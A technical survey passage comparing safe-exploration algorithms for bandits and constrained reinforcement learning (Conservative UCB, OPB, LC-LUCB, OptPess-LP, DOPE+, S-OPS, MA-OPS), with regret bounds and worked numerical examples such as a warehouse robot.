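A company may tolerate bad rounds as long as its total revenue holds up. *Conservative Bandits* requires the learner's total reward to stay at or above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's, so the learner can risk only the surplus on exploration.

In the paper's simulations, the baseline earns 0.5 per round on average, the best arm 0.6, and three other arms 0.4 each. With α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.45 per round, so a round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget, the best arm adds 0.15, and each of the other three subtracts 0.05.

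The learner doesn't know these averages at first. An untried arm might earn nothing and use up 0.45, which takes nine baseline rounds to save, so the learner can first experiment in round 10. Under this rule, the first experiment can happen in round 1/α whatever the baseline earns. With α = 0.01, the learner has to wait until round 100.

The simplest algorithm, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the whole run, then runs that algorithm without further checks. If the possible loss is 200 and each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, the baseline phase lasts 4,000 rounds.

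*Conservative Bandits* proposes a better method, Conservative UCB, which spends the budget as it comes in. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". In each round the algorithm

1. finds the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of reward;
2. calculates a pessimistic budget, using the lower end of the confidence interval for every arm played so far and for the proposed arm;
3. plays the proposed arm if this budget is at least zero, and the baseline otherwise.

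The algorithm recalculates the value of past plays as its estimates improve. An arm that looked worthless after one trial may turn out to have earned nearly as much as the baseline, which frees budget without another baseline round.

With K alternatives to the baseline, an average baseline reward of μ₀ and a logarithmic factor L, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

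with probability at least 1 − δ, and the constraint holds throughout. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. For BudgetFirst, the factor 1/(αμ₀) multiplies the whole square-root term. Leaving out logarithms, the price of the constraint is smaller for Conservative UCB by a factor of √(T/K), which is 50 for four alternatives and 10,000 rounds. The logarithms reduce this advantage considerably in short runs.

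A more detailed form of the bound shows that the regret added by the safety constraint also depends on the arms' average rewards. This added regret is low if the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards those alternatives and loses little while it plays the baseline. If the operator doesn't know the baseline's average reward, the learner can estimate it during the run, which raises a constant in the bound from 6 to 7.

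The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm that satisfies the constraint whatever the alternatives earn, some set of alternatives leads to an expected regret of at least

the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2,

provided T is large enough. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and μ₀ = 0.5, the term with α is the larger one only if α is below about 0.006. A company that can afford to lose 10% of its revenue therefore has no proof that the constraint makes its problem harder, whereas one that can afford only 0.1% does. The lower bound holds even if the learner has to meet the requirement only at the end of the run.

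These results assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. If an adversary may choose the rewards of the alternatives, the proven bound on the regret added by the safety constraint rises to KL²/(αμ₀)². With αμ₀ = 0.05, the factor 1/(αμ₀) = 20 becomes 1/(αμ₀)² = 400. The paper leaves open whether the problem is that much harder or the algorithm and its analysis could be improved.

Some of the extra regret comes from uncertainty about the budget, not from the constraint itself. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares ordinary UCB and its conservative version with an oracle version that can evaluate the constraint exactly. Better estimates could remove the difference in regret between the conservative version and the oracle.

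### Conservative learners with richer models

In most applications the best choice depends on the context, such as the customer or the time of day. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* handles this for rewards that are linear in known features, and the term that the constraint adds to its regret bound does not grow with T. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear functions, including neural networks. It uses costs instead of rewards and requires the learner's total cost to stay below 1 + α times the baseline's.

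Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, uses any method of online regression to predict the cost of each of K arms. It gives an arm a lower probability the more its predicted cost exceeds the lowest prediction:

probability of arm a = 1/(K + γ × predicted excess cost),

and the arm with the lowest prediction gets the rest. With four arms and γ = 100, an arm that looks 0.1 worse gets about 7%, and one that looks 0.5 worse gets about 2%. The algorithm draws an arm, checks whether playing it could break the constraint, and falls back on the baseline if so.

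Neural networks don't come with reliable confidence intervals for each arm, so the check uses a single allowance for all prediction errors so far. After n exploratory rounds, the allowance is

16 × √(n × (R + log(4/δ))),

where R bounds the regression method's own regret. The constant 16 makes this very cautious. Even with R = 1, the smallest value the theory permits, and δ = 0.05, the allowance after 100 exploratory rounds is about 371. If the baseline costs 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, the constraint leaves only 0.05 per round to cover it. The learner would need about 7,400 rounds to get that far, unless its exploratory choices had already saved money. An operator who reduces the constant to speed up learning loses the proof of safety.

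With a neural network, the regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, up to logarithmic factors. In the general theorem, the second term also depends on how far the baseline is from the optimum. If the baseline is the best choice in some contexts and a poor one in others, the guaranteed gap is zero and K/α becomes K/α², which is ten times as large when α = 0.1.

The regret bound for a second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces T in the first term with the total loss of the best policy. If that policy's loss averages 0.01 per round, its total over 10,000 rounds is 100. With four arms, replacing T with 100 reduces √(KT) from 200 to 20. Deb and colleagues report that both algorithms outperformed earlier ones on real-world data while satisfying the constraint.

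The choice of baseline can also reduce the reward lost to the safety constraint. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (October 2026) studies a randomized baseline that gives every arm some probability, so the learner gathers information about the alternatives even while playing the baseline. The paper's algorithm keeps the expected total loss relative to the baseline below a bound that grows only logarithmically with T. This bound is an absolute amount instead of a percentage of revenue, which suits a company with a fixed reserve.

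### Keeping the expected cost of each round below a threshold

When the cost limit applies to every round, low-cost rounds can't offset high-cost ones. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* includes a version in which the learner may choose an arm at random, as long as the expected cost of that choice is at most τ. Randomizing can raise the achievable reward as well as help with learning. Suppose τ = 0.5, the baseline arm has an expected cost of 0.3 and an expected reward of 0.4, and another arm has an expected cost of 0.7 and an expected reward of 0.9. Choosing each arm with probability 1/2 gives an expected cost of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an expected reward of 0.65, which is higher than the baseline's.

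For K separate arms, the paper's algorithm OPB raises its estimates of each arm's reward and cost. It then chooses the mixture of arms with the highest estimated reward, subject to an estimated cost of at most τ. This is a small linear program, and there is always an optimal mixture that uses at most two arms.

Ordinary optimism about rewards isn't enough here. Early in the run, the high cost estimates may rule out the best safe mixture, and the learner might then settle for something worse. OPB therefore widens its reward intervals by a factor of

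1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d,

where r₀ is the baseline's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward. With r₀ = 0.4, the factor is 7 for a margin of 0.2 and 25 for a margin of 0.05.

The proof uses the mixing argument. If the confidence width is β, a learner can combine the best safe mixture with the baseline, giving the best mixture a weight of at least d/(d + 2β), and still pass the pessimistic cost test. The width counts twice because the cost estimate may be too high by β and the test adds another β. The wider reward intervals make up for the reward lost to the baseline's share, so the learner's optimistic estimate is never below the true value of the best safe policy, as in the usual proof for UCB.

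The resulting regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) × √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. If costs and rewards are linear in m features, m√T replaces √(KT). The paper writes d for the number of features and τ − c₀ for the margin. For nonlinear functions, the ratio (1 − r₀)/d multiplies only the part of the regret that comes from learning the costs. Corresponding bounds for whole episodes also depend on the Slater margin ρ.

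The bound's constants are too large to predict the loss in a short run. For four arms, 10,000 rounds, r₀ = 0.4, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 36,000, but a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 10,000. The bound is more useful for judging how the loss changes with the margin and the number of rounds.

The paper's lower bound for the linear case is of order

max(m√T, (1 − r₀)/d²).

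For K arms, the exact form is the larger of √((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀)/(21d²). With the numbers above, the first term is 6.4 and the second is 0.7. Reducing the margin to 0.05 raises the second term to 11.4. When the second term is larger, the theorem applies only if T is at least about 22/d², which is 8,700 rounds for this margin.

If the margin is as small as this condition allows, the lower bound grows in proportion to T. The paper concludes that learning is then impossible in the worst case. But the proven loss per round is small, only about 0.0013 with r₀ = 0.4.

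A large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Without constants and logarithms, the upper bound √T/d is 1,000 when T = 10,000 and d = 0.1, while the terms in the lower bound, √T and 1/d², are both 100. The lower bound therefore leaves room for a much better algorithm, perhaps one where safety adds a separate term to the regret, as in Conservative UCB, instead of multiplying √T. The paper also leaves open whether 1/d² is the right dependence on d in the lower bound.

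An operator who doesn't know the baseline's exact cost and reward can begin by playing only the baseline for a period. The regret from this period grows logarithmically with T, but it contains the factor (1 − r₀)/d², so it is again large when the margin is small. If there are several cost limits, the smallest margin determines the bound.

### Making every action safe

The mixture in the example above exceeds the limit in half of all rounds. This may be acceptable if the limit is on a customer's annoyance at notifications, but not if it is on a drug's side effects. Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, objects that alternating between placebos and harmful doses has no benefit. In such applications, each action must satisfy the limit by itself.

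This requirement makes learning impossible when the arms are unrelated. The learner can find out an arm's cost only by playing it, which may already break the limit, and playing the baseline reveals nothing about the other arms. The arms therefore need some structure that lets the learner infer one arm's cost from another's.

Most work assumes that an action is a list of m numbers, such as the doses of m drugs, and that its expected cost is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. The learner can then give every patient a treatment between the baseline and a candidate, instead of tossing a coin to choose one of the two. If d = 0.2 and w = 0.1, it can go two thirds of the way from the baseline to the candidate and keep the treatment's cost at or below τ.

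This requires every point on the line from the baseline to the candidate to be available. Drug doses meet this requirement, but surgery does not, because a clinic can't perform part of an operation. The cost must also be close to linear, or an intermediate dose might be more dangerous than both the baseline and the candidate. Learners in systems with states face a similar restriction when they rely on linear models.

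*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) applies this idea to a limit on the reward itself. The expected reward of each action must stay above a threshold b, which is lower than the baseline's reward b₀. The algorithm explores by blending a known safe action with a random one, and it plays the action that looks best whenever the lower end of that action's confidence interval is above b. The difference b₀ − b determines how far it can explore. The algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T.

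A per-round limit of this kind is stricter than a limit on the total. Khezeli and Bitar show that a learner satisfying it with b = (1 − α)b₀ also satisfies the conservative bandit constraint, if the failure probabilities over all rounds sum to at most δ. But their problem is easier in one respect, because the best action earns at least b₀ and so always lies safely above the threshold. When costs are separate from rewards, the best safe action may lie exactly on the limit.

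### Why the position of the optimum matters

Suppose a drug works better at higher doses, and the highest safe dose is 0.6. A learner that knows this limit only to within w can certify doses up to 0.6 − w as safe. If the largest available dose is 0.5, the learner can certify it once w falls to 0.1, and from then on the constraint no longer reduces its reward. If doses up to 0.6 are available, the best safe dose is at the limit, and the learner's dose falls short of it by w in every round. The distance between the cost of the best safe action and the limit is the slack, s, which is separate from the initial margin d that describes the baseline.

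*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) derives regret bounds for both cases. In its setting, the same unknown weights determine both the learner's loss and the quantity the constraint limits. The learner observes the loss with noise but never observes the constrained quantity.

The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. In the first, it plays random actions from a small region around the baseline, where an upper bound on the size of the weights guarantees safety. In the second, it keeps a set of weight vectors consistent with the data, permits only actions that would be safe under every vector in the set, and plays the permitted action with the lowest optimistic loss.

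If the slack s is positive and the learner knows it, the first phase takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/s², up to logarithmic factors. After that, the permitted actions include the best safe one with high probability, and total regret is of order √T. The first phase also takes longer when the initial safe region is small, because the effects of small changes in the action are hard to detect in noisy losses. Halving the region's radius makes the phase about four times as long.

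If the slack is zero or unknown, the bound is of order T^(2/3). After E rounds of exploration, the learner's uncertainty is about 1/√E, and it may lose that much in each remaining round. The total, leaving out constants, is

E + T/√E.

The two parts are equal when E = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the learner explores for 10,000 rounds and then loses another 10,000 at the boundary. A regret of √T would be only 1,000.

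The proof for Safe-LUCB relies only on the accuracy from the exploration phase, although by the mixing argument the loss at the boundary should shrink as the learner collects more data. This is because Safe-LUCB observes only an action's loss, which combines the weights differently from the constraint. Playing the same action repeatedly may therefore give a very precise estimate of its loss without revealing more about its safety.

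Amani and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the slack as it explores and stops exploring once it has done enough. It improved on the cautious schedule in simulations where the slack was positive, but they give no separate regret bound for it.

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) obtains a rate of √T without any slack if the learner observes the cost of each action. Every action near the limit then also provides a measurement of the cost there. Its algorithm, LC-LUCB, has regret of order

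(1 + (1 − r₀)/d) × m√T,

and the lower bound for the linear case also applies. If the available actions form a finite number of lines starting at the baseline, the calculation is fast. The algorithm finds the farthest point on each line that it can certify as safe, and compares the optimistic rewards of these points and the baseline.

In simulations with ten features, LC-LUCB had lower regret at cost limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 than Safe-LTS, which Moradipari and colleagues proposed in 2019. Learning was harder at the lower limits. At 0.8 the constraint did not change the best action, because its cost was below 0.561. Each result is an average of only ten runs.

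*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, however, reports that its method gives the faster rate for the problem of Amani and colleagues only in special cases, such as when the action set is convex and the constraint limits the observed loss itself. An operator who can measure the constrained quantity, even with noise, should do so, because the proven rate then doesn't depend on where the optimum lies.

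Another way to avoid the slow rate is to tolerate some violations. Chen studies learners that are optimistic about both reward and safety, so they try an action until the data show it to be unsafe. Chen sums the excess risk over unsafe rounds without letting very safe rounds offset it. For separate arms, both regret and total excess risk grow logarithmically. For linear problems, regret is still logarithmic, but the excess risk grows at a rate between log T and √T. If the excess risk were √T, it would total 100 over 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. This may be acceptable when side effects are mild, but it doesn't satisfy a hard constraint.

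### Comparing the guarantees

Before choosing an algorithm, an operator can put the planned number of rounds and the known margin into the rates below. The rates omit constants and logarithms, so the thresholds in the last column are only rough warnings. The figures in brackets are for 10,000 rounds and, where the rate depends on K, four alternatives.

| Constraint | Knowledge needed at the start | Regret rate | Sign that the margin is too small |
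|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward at least 1 − α of the baseline's | A baseline action; its average reward helps but isn't essential | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) | αμ₀ is below √(K/T) (0.02), so the price of the constraint exceeds ordinary regret |
| Expected cost of each randomized round at most τ | A baseline with cost below τ; its cost and reward, or time to estimate them | (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) × √(KT) | d is below 2/√T (0.02), or the baseline's share of rounds hardly falls |
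| Every action safe, with observed linear costs | The same, plus a line of available actions from the baseline to each candidate | (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) × m√T | The learner's actions stay close to the baseline |
| Every action safe, with the constrained quantity unobserved | A bound on the unknown weights, a small safe region and, for the faster rate, the slack s | √T with known positive slack, otherwise T^(2/3) | s is below 1/T^(1/3) (0.046), so knowing it no longer shortens exploration |

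## Choosing a safe learner for whole episodes

Unlike in a bandit, an action in an MDP changes the state, so it can affect costs later in the episode. The learner therefore has to estimate where its actions lead as well as what they cost. As in a bandit, it needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the threshold.

In this example, a warehouse robot works in episodes of H = 10 steps and has S = 10 states and A = 4 actions. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay at or below τ = 3. The baseline has an expected total cost of 2.9, so the initial margin d is 0.1. The most cautious policy has an expected total cost of 2, so the Slater margin ρ is 1. The operator knows d but not ρ.

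### How papers count violations

Suppose the robot alternates between a policy with a cost of 2.5 and one with a cost of 3.5. After 1,000 episodes, its total cost is 1,000 times the threshold of 3. The total violation is zero if safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones, and 500 × 0.5 = 250 if only the excess in unsafe episodes counts. A hard constraint treats every unsafe episode as a failure, so the robot has failed 500 times.

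Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the measure that allows cancellation weak regret and the one that doesn't strong regret. They point out that an algorithm can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode. This happens in practice with primal-dual methods, which put a penalty weight on the safety constraint, raise it when the policy violates the constraint and lower it when the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The policy tends to swing back and forth across the safety threshold, and only its average settles down. They add a regularization term that damps the swings, and prove that strong regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

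Even slow growth of strong regret allows violations. A total excess of √T is 1,000 after a million episodes. That could mean 1,000 episodes that each exceed the threshold by 1, or a million that each exceed it by 0.001. The bound allows both, though an operator might accept only the second.

The word "hard" in a paper's title doesn't tell readers which measure of violation the paper uses. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "hard constraint violation" to mean total violation without cancellation, and then require it to be zero. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, apply "hard" to three settings, only one of which rules out violations in every episode.

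The learners below meet that strictest standard with probability at least 1 − δ. But the standard limits only the expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the threshold. If a high cost means a collision, the operator needs a limit on the probability of failure or a shield that forbids failure.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

The first algorithm with sublinear regret and no violations for unknown transitions was OptPess-LP, from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. It assumes the best about rewards, so that it has a reason to try unfamiliar actions, and the worst about costs, so that it tries them only when they are safe. For each combination of state, action and step, it uses a confidence width β = √(Z/n), where n is the number of visits and Z is a logarithmic factor. In every episode,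 the algorithm

1. estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes;
2. raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS) × β, where the HS part covers errors in the transition probabilities;
3. raises each estimated reward by (1 + HS) × (1 + 4H/d) × β;
4. calculates the baseline's total cost from the raised estimates, and runs the baseline if this comes to at least (c₀ + τ)/2, halfway between the baseline's true cost c₀ and the threshold;
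5. otherwise runs the policy with the highest raised reward among all policies whose raised cost is at most τ.

The last step is a linear program whose size is proportional to S × A × H. Like the wide reward intervals in OPB, the factor 4H/d in the third step makes up for the reward that cautious cost estimates rule out, by the mixing argument. With the robot's numbers, the algorithm adds about 40,500 × β to each reward, although no reward exceeds 1.

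For d of at most 1, Liu and colleagues prove that regret is of order

H³√(S³AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d²,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't grow with T, but it can outlast any realistic run. Much of the reason lies in the fourth step, as a calculation for the robot shows. Suppose its baseline always takes the same path through the states, which is the best case because every episode then adds a visit to each estimate on the path. After n episodes, the raised cost exceeds the true one by about

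H × (1 + HS) × √(Z/n) = 1,010 × √(Z/n).

The algorithm can leave the baseline only when this falls below d/2 = 0.05. For a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.05, Z is about 28, so n would have to exceed 11 billion and the robot would follow its baseline for the entire run.

This slowness comes from the algorithm itself, because its wide intervals determine which policies it may run. Narrower intervals would let the robot learn something, but the operator would lose the proof of safety, as with C-SquareCB.

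### Narrower allowances for unknown transitions

Later work reduced the allowance for transition errors. DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, lowered the factor √(S³) in the main term to √(S²), that is, to S. DOPE+, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, also lowered H³ to H^2.5, which gives

H^2.5 × S√(AT)/d

for the main term.

The saving in H comes from a tighter bound on the errors that wrong transition probabilities cause in the learner's cost estimate. The size of such an error depends on how much the remaining cost differs between the possible next states. DOPE assumes the largest possible difference, H, at every step. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and this variance is the sum of the steps' contributions. If the steps contribute equally, each has a variance of at most H and a standard deviation of at most √H. In an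 episode of 100 steps, a typical step then needs an allowance based on 10 instead of 100.

In the algorithm, this replaces a coefficient of 2H with one of 8√H, which is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds correction terms. One is proportional to 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits to a state and action. For the robot, this term alone stays above 1, the highest cost a step can have, until that state and action have been visited about 50 billion times. The improved rate therefore describes very long runs and is little help in choosing between the two algorithms for the robot.

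Yu and colleagues cite the lower bound for learning without constraints, H^1.5 × √(SAT), as a benchmark. When the baseline's margin is a fixed share of H, the main term for DOPE+ is √S times this bound.

### Mixing whole policies

The three algorithms so far assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution, which fails for a robot whose jobs change in value from day to day. S-OPS, from Stradi and colleagues, allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as costs come from a fixed distribution. Its regret compares the learner with the single safe policy that would have earned the most over the whole run.

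S-OPS keeps a candidate policy and updates it after every episode to favour actions that have earned well. The candidate only has to meet the threshold under optimistic cost estimates, so it may be unsafe. The algorithm then calculates a pessimistic cost w for it, using the highest plausible costs and visit probabilities. If w is above τ, the algorithm tosses a biased coin at the start of the episode and runs the baseline with probability

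λ = (w − τ)/(w − c₀),

and the candidate otherwise. This is the mixing rule for one-step decisions applied to whole policies. With several constraints, the algorithm uses the largest λ.

In the robot's first episode, the candidate chooses actions uniformly at random and w is 10, the highest possible cost. Then λ = 7/7.1, so the baseline runs with probability 98.6%. The expected cost is at most 0.986 × 2.9 + 0.014 × 10 = 3, as required. But in about one in 71 such episodes, the robot follows an unchecked policy for all ten steps.

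Learning is also slow because the candidate runs so rarely. In S-OPS, the confidence width for the cost of a state-action pair stays at its maximum of 1 until the learner has visited the pair about 91 times (for a million episodes and δ = 0.05). If only the candidate visits the pair, and it runs once in 71 episodes, this takes about 6,500 episodes.

The original regret bound for S-OPS grows like √T/d² when d is below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a bound that grows like √T/d for the same algorithm. The earlier proof used the candidate's lowest possible chance of running, d/H, for every episode. The new proof uses the actual chance in each episode. If the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the threshold by e, the baseline runs e/d times on average for each run of the candidate. The sum of e over the candidate's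 runs grows only like √T, because each run supplies data that reduce e. The total number of baseline runs therefore grows like √T/d.

### Finding a better baseline first

With a margin of 0.1, the robot can explore very little. But a policy with a margin of 1 exists, and if the operator had known it from the start, the regret bound would be ten times smaller. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS searches for such a policy before it optimizes for reward.

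The search starts from the same random policy as S-OPS, with an assumed cost of H, and mixes it with the baseline. Each time an exploratory policy has run once, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. **Optimistic search.** Using the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable plausible transitions, it finds the policy with the largest margin. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least as large as the true ρ.
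2. **Check of the old baseline.** If d is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and the original baseline stays.
3. **Pessimistic evaluation.** Otherwise, the algorithm calculates the highest plausible cost w of the policy it has just found. The policy's guaranteed margin is τ − w, which may be negative.
4. **Stopping test.** If the guaranteed margin is at least half the optimistic one, the search ends and the new policy becomes the baseline.
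5. **Mixing.** If the test fails, the algorithm applies the mixing rule of S-OPS in each episode until the new policy has run once. It then updates its estimates and returns to the first step.

When the search is over, S-OPS takes the remaining episodes with the selected baseline and begins to learn about reward. The robot's search might go like this:

| Optimistic margin | Highest plausible cost w | Guaranteed margin 3 − w | What the algorithm does |
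|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.0 | −2.0 | Runs the baseline about 20 times for each exploratory run |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | Runs the new policy without mixing, because it is safe, but keeps searching |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | Stops and adopts the new policy, since 0.7 is more than half of 1.2 |

The stopping test does not require knowing ρ. With high probability, the optimistic margin is at least ρ, so a guaranteed margin of half the optimistic one is at least ρ/2. Requiring the guaranteed margin to equal the optimistic one would make the search much longer, or endless, because the two estimates never quite become equal.

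The same test limits the length of the search. While the search continues, the gap between the optimistic and the guaranteed margin is more than ρ/2, so after N exploratory runs the gaps add up to more than Nρ/2. But the gaps shrink as the data improve, so their sum grows only like √N. N is therefore at most of order 1/ρ², and the sum of the gaps is then of order 1/ρ. Each unit of gap requires at most 1/d baseline runs, so the whole search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.

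The total regret, without the factors for states, actions and horizon, is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

where the first term comes from learning about reward with the better baseline and the second from the search. For a problem with one-step episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the rates without constants or logarithms are:

| Episodes T | S-OPS, √T/d | MA-OPS, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,160 | 1,300 |
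| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 |

In a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a learner can lose at most T over T episodes, so neither rate gives a useful bound for the first 1,000 episodes. After a million episodes, the S-OPS rate corresponds to a loss of 0.1 per episode and the MA-OPS rate to 0.011. The old S-OPS rate, √T/d², would give a total loss of 10 million, ten times the largest possible loss.

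The gain can't exceed the ratio ρ/d, so an operator whose baseline already has a good margin gets little from the search. MA-OPS also discards its search data when it switches to S-OPS, which starts with all its counts at zero. The algorithm needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, so d may be small because that bound is loose. In that case, running the baseline alone for a while to measure its cost more precisely may raise d without any risk.

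### Why neither term can be avoided

Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound of the same order, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), for every algorithm that is safe in all episodes with high probability. It applies when ρ is at most 1/8 and T is at least 1/(dρ). The proof uses two pairs of problems, each with one step per episode, three actions and a cost limit of 0.5. For example, when d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the baseline action has a cost of 0.49.

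The first pair of problems produces the term √T/ρ. The cautious action costs 0.4, and both it and the baseline earn half a unit less than a third action. The third action costs exactly 0.5, the limit, in one problem and ε = 1/(8√T) more in the other. T observations are too few to tell the two problems apart reliably, so a safe learner must always choose one of the other two actions with probability at least ε/(ε + ρ), in case the third is over the limit. For a million episodes, ε is 0.000125 and this probability is about 0.125%. If the third action was safe all along, the learner has lost about 620 in reward unnecessarily. A larger ρ would reduce the loss, because a more cautious action needs less probability to offset the possible excess.

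In the second pair, the baseline earns one unit less than either of the other two actions. One of those actions has cost 0.4 and the other 0.7, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A mixture that is safe in both problems can give the two actions a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d), or one sixth here. The learner therefore tries them with frequency of order d/ρ, and each trial yields information of order ρ² because their costs differ by a multiple of ρ. The information gained per episode is thus of order dρ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to find the safe action, and it loses most of a unit in each.

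The constants in this second argument are so small that, with these margins, the proof guarantees only two such episodes, compared with a rate of 1,000. The theorem shows how the search lengthens as the margins shrink, but it does not rule out an algorithm that searches much faster than MA-OPS at any given margin. It also does not establish whether the factors for states, actions and horizon are necessary.

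In both pairs of problems, rewards stay fixed from episode to episode. The difficulty comes entirely from the unknown costs, so even a learner that knew every reward in advance would face it. The lower bound therefore also holds when rewards come from a fixed distribution, as in OptPess-LP and DOPE+. MA-OPS assumes nothing about how rewards arise, so its guarantee covers this setting too, and the best possible dependence on T, d and ρ is the same for arbitrary rewards as for rewards from a fixed distribution.

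The result also applies to bandits, because the problems in its proof have one step per episode and a limit on the expected cost of each randomized round, as in OPB. The earlier lower bound for that setting left open whether safety could add a separate term to the regret instead of multiplying √T. The new result shows that, in the worst case, safety must multiply √T by 1/ρ.

### When the bounds become informative

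The factors for states, actions and horizon change the comparison for whole episodes. Zuo and Stradi count each state separately at every step, for a total of about HS. The table below gives the rates in terms of S. Its last column shows, for the robot with H = 10, S = 10, A = 4, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the number of episodes after which each bound falls below HT, the most any learner can lose.

| Algorithm | Regret rate for d of at most 1 | Episodes needed |
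|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d² | 10 billion |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 × S√(AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d² | 4.4 billion |
| S-OPS, new proof | H³S√(AT)/d + H⁴S³A/d | 480 million |
| MA-OPS | H³S√(AT)/ρ + H⁵S³A/(dρ) | 440 million |

At one episode a minute, 440 million episodes take about 840 years, and the omitted constants and logarithms would add to that. The tenfold advantage of MA-OPS over S-OPS takes even longer to appear, because the search term alone is 4 billion. Even after 10 billion episodes, the rates are about 20 billion for S-OPS and 6 billion for MA-OPS.

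Small problems need fewer episodes. With three states, three steps, two actions and the same margins relative to H (d = 0.03 and ρ = 0.3), the MA-OPS rate falls below the largest possible loss after about 580,000 episodes. A simulator or web service can feasibly run that many, but most robots and clinics cannot.

If the regret bound is uninformative, the operator has no assurance about reward, although the learner may still do well. Safety is unaffected, since the guarantee on expected cost applies from the first episode whatever T is. The operator should run the algorithm in a simulator of similar size, with the intervals it will use in the real task, and track the share of episodes in which the baseline runs. If that share has hardly fallen by the end of the planned run, the operator could get nearly the same reward from the baseline alone.

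### Staying close to a baseline's return

Some operators have no separate cost to limit, and want each patient or student to do nearly as well as under the current policy. Conservative bandits constrain only the running total of reward, so a learner that has built up a surplus can then have one very bad round. Garcelon and colleagues applied this kind of constraint to MDPs in 2020. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) object in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can then concentrate its exploration on a single episode, which in a hospital may be a single patient.

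Their constraint gives each episode an exploration budget η. At each step, the learner compares the value of taking its action and then following the baseline with the value of following the baseline immediately. Any shortfall counts against the budget, and later gains don't restore it. The baseline improves during the run because the algorithm recalculates it from all the data so far. Once the learner has discovered a better treatment, it must do nearly as well as that treatment.

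The algorithm works like a shield. It follows an optimistic exploration policy until its pessimistic estimate of the shortfall exceeds η/2, then switches to the baseline. With η = 1 and actions that each fall short by 0.3, it switches after the second action, when the total reaches 0.6. The last action before a switch is assumed to add at most η/2, so the total stays within η.

Used in this simple way, the shield would keep the learner from ever exploring the states that come late in an episode, because the budget would run out early every time. Regret would then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Xu and colleagues avoid this by stitching episodes together. Their algorithm records the state in which it switched to the baseline. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. Once the exploratory stretches add up to H steps,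 they are equivalent to one full episode of unrestricted exploration.

Xu and colleagues report regret similar to that of the unrestricted algorithm, up to a constant factor, which can be large. They assume that every policy gets from any state to any other within H/2 steps on average, so by Markov's inequality an attempt to return to the recorded state succeeds at least half the time. In the worst case, each success yields only one exploratory step, so a full exploratory episode takes up to about 2H real episodes, or 40 when H = 20.

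The assumptions also exclude many dangerous systems. No mistake can be permanent if every policy can reach every state, and no single action can be disastrous if none can fall short by more than η/2. A treatment that might kill the patient violates both assumptions. The method suits decisions in which harm builds up gradually and the learner can still correct its course, such as choosing exercises for a student.

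Xu and colleagues tested it on two treatment tasks, one for sepsis and one for HIV. The algorithm learned about as efficiently as existing ones and broke the exploration constraint much less often. The HIV task has continuous states, which the proof doesn't cover, so they used a deep-learning version without a guarantee.

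## Keeping every step safe in large and continuous systems

When a cost limit applies to every step of an episode, and not only to the episode's expected total, the learner must look ahead, because an action that is harmless now can lead to a state where every available action breaks the limit.

### Unsafe states as well as unsafe actions

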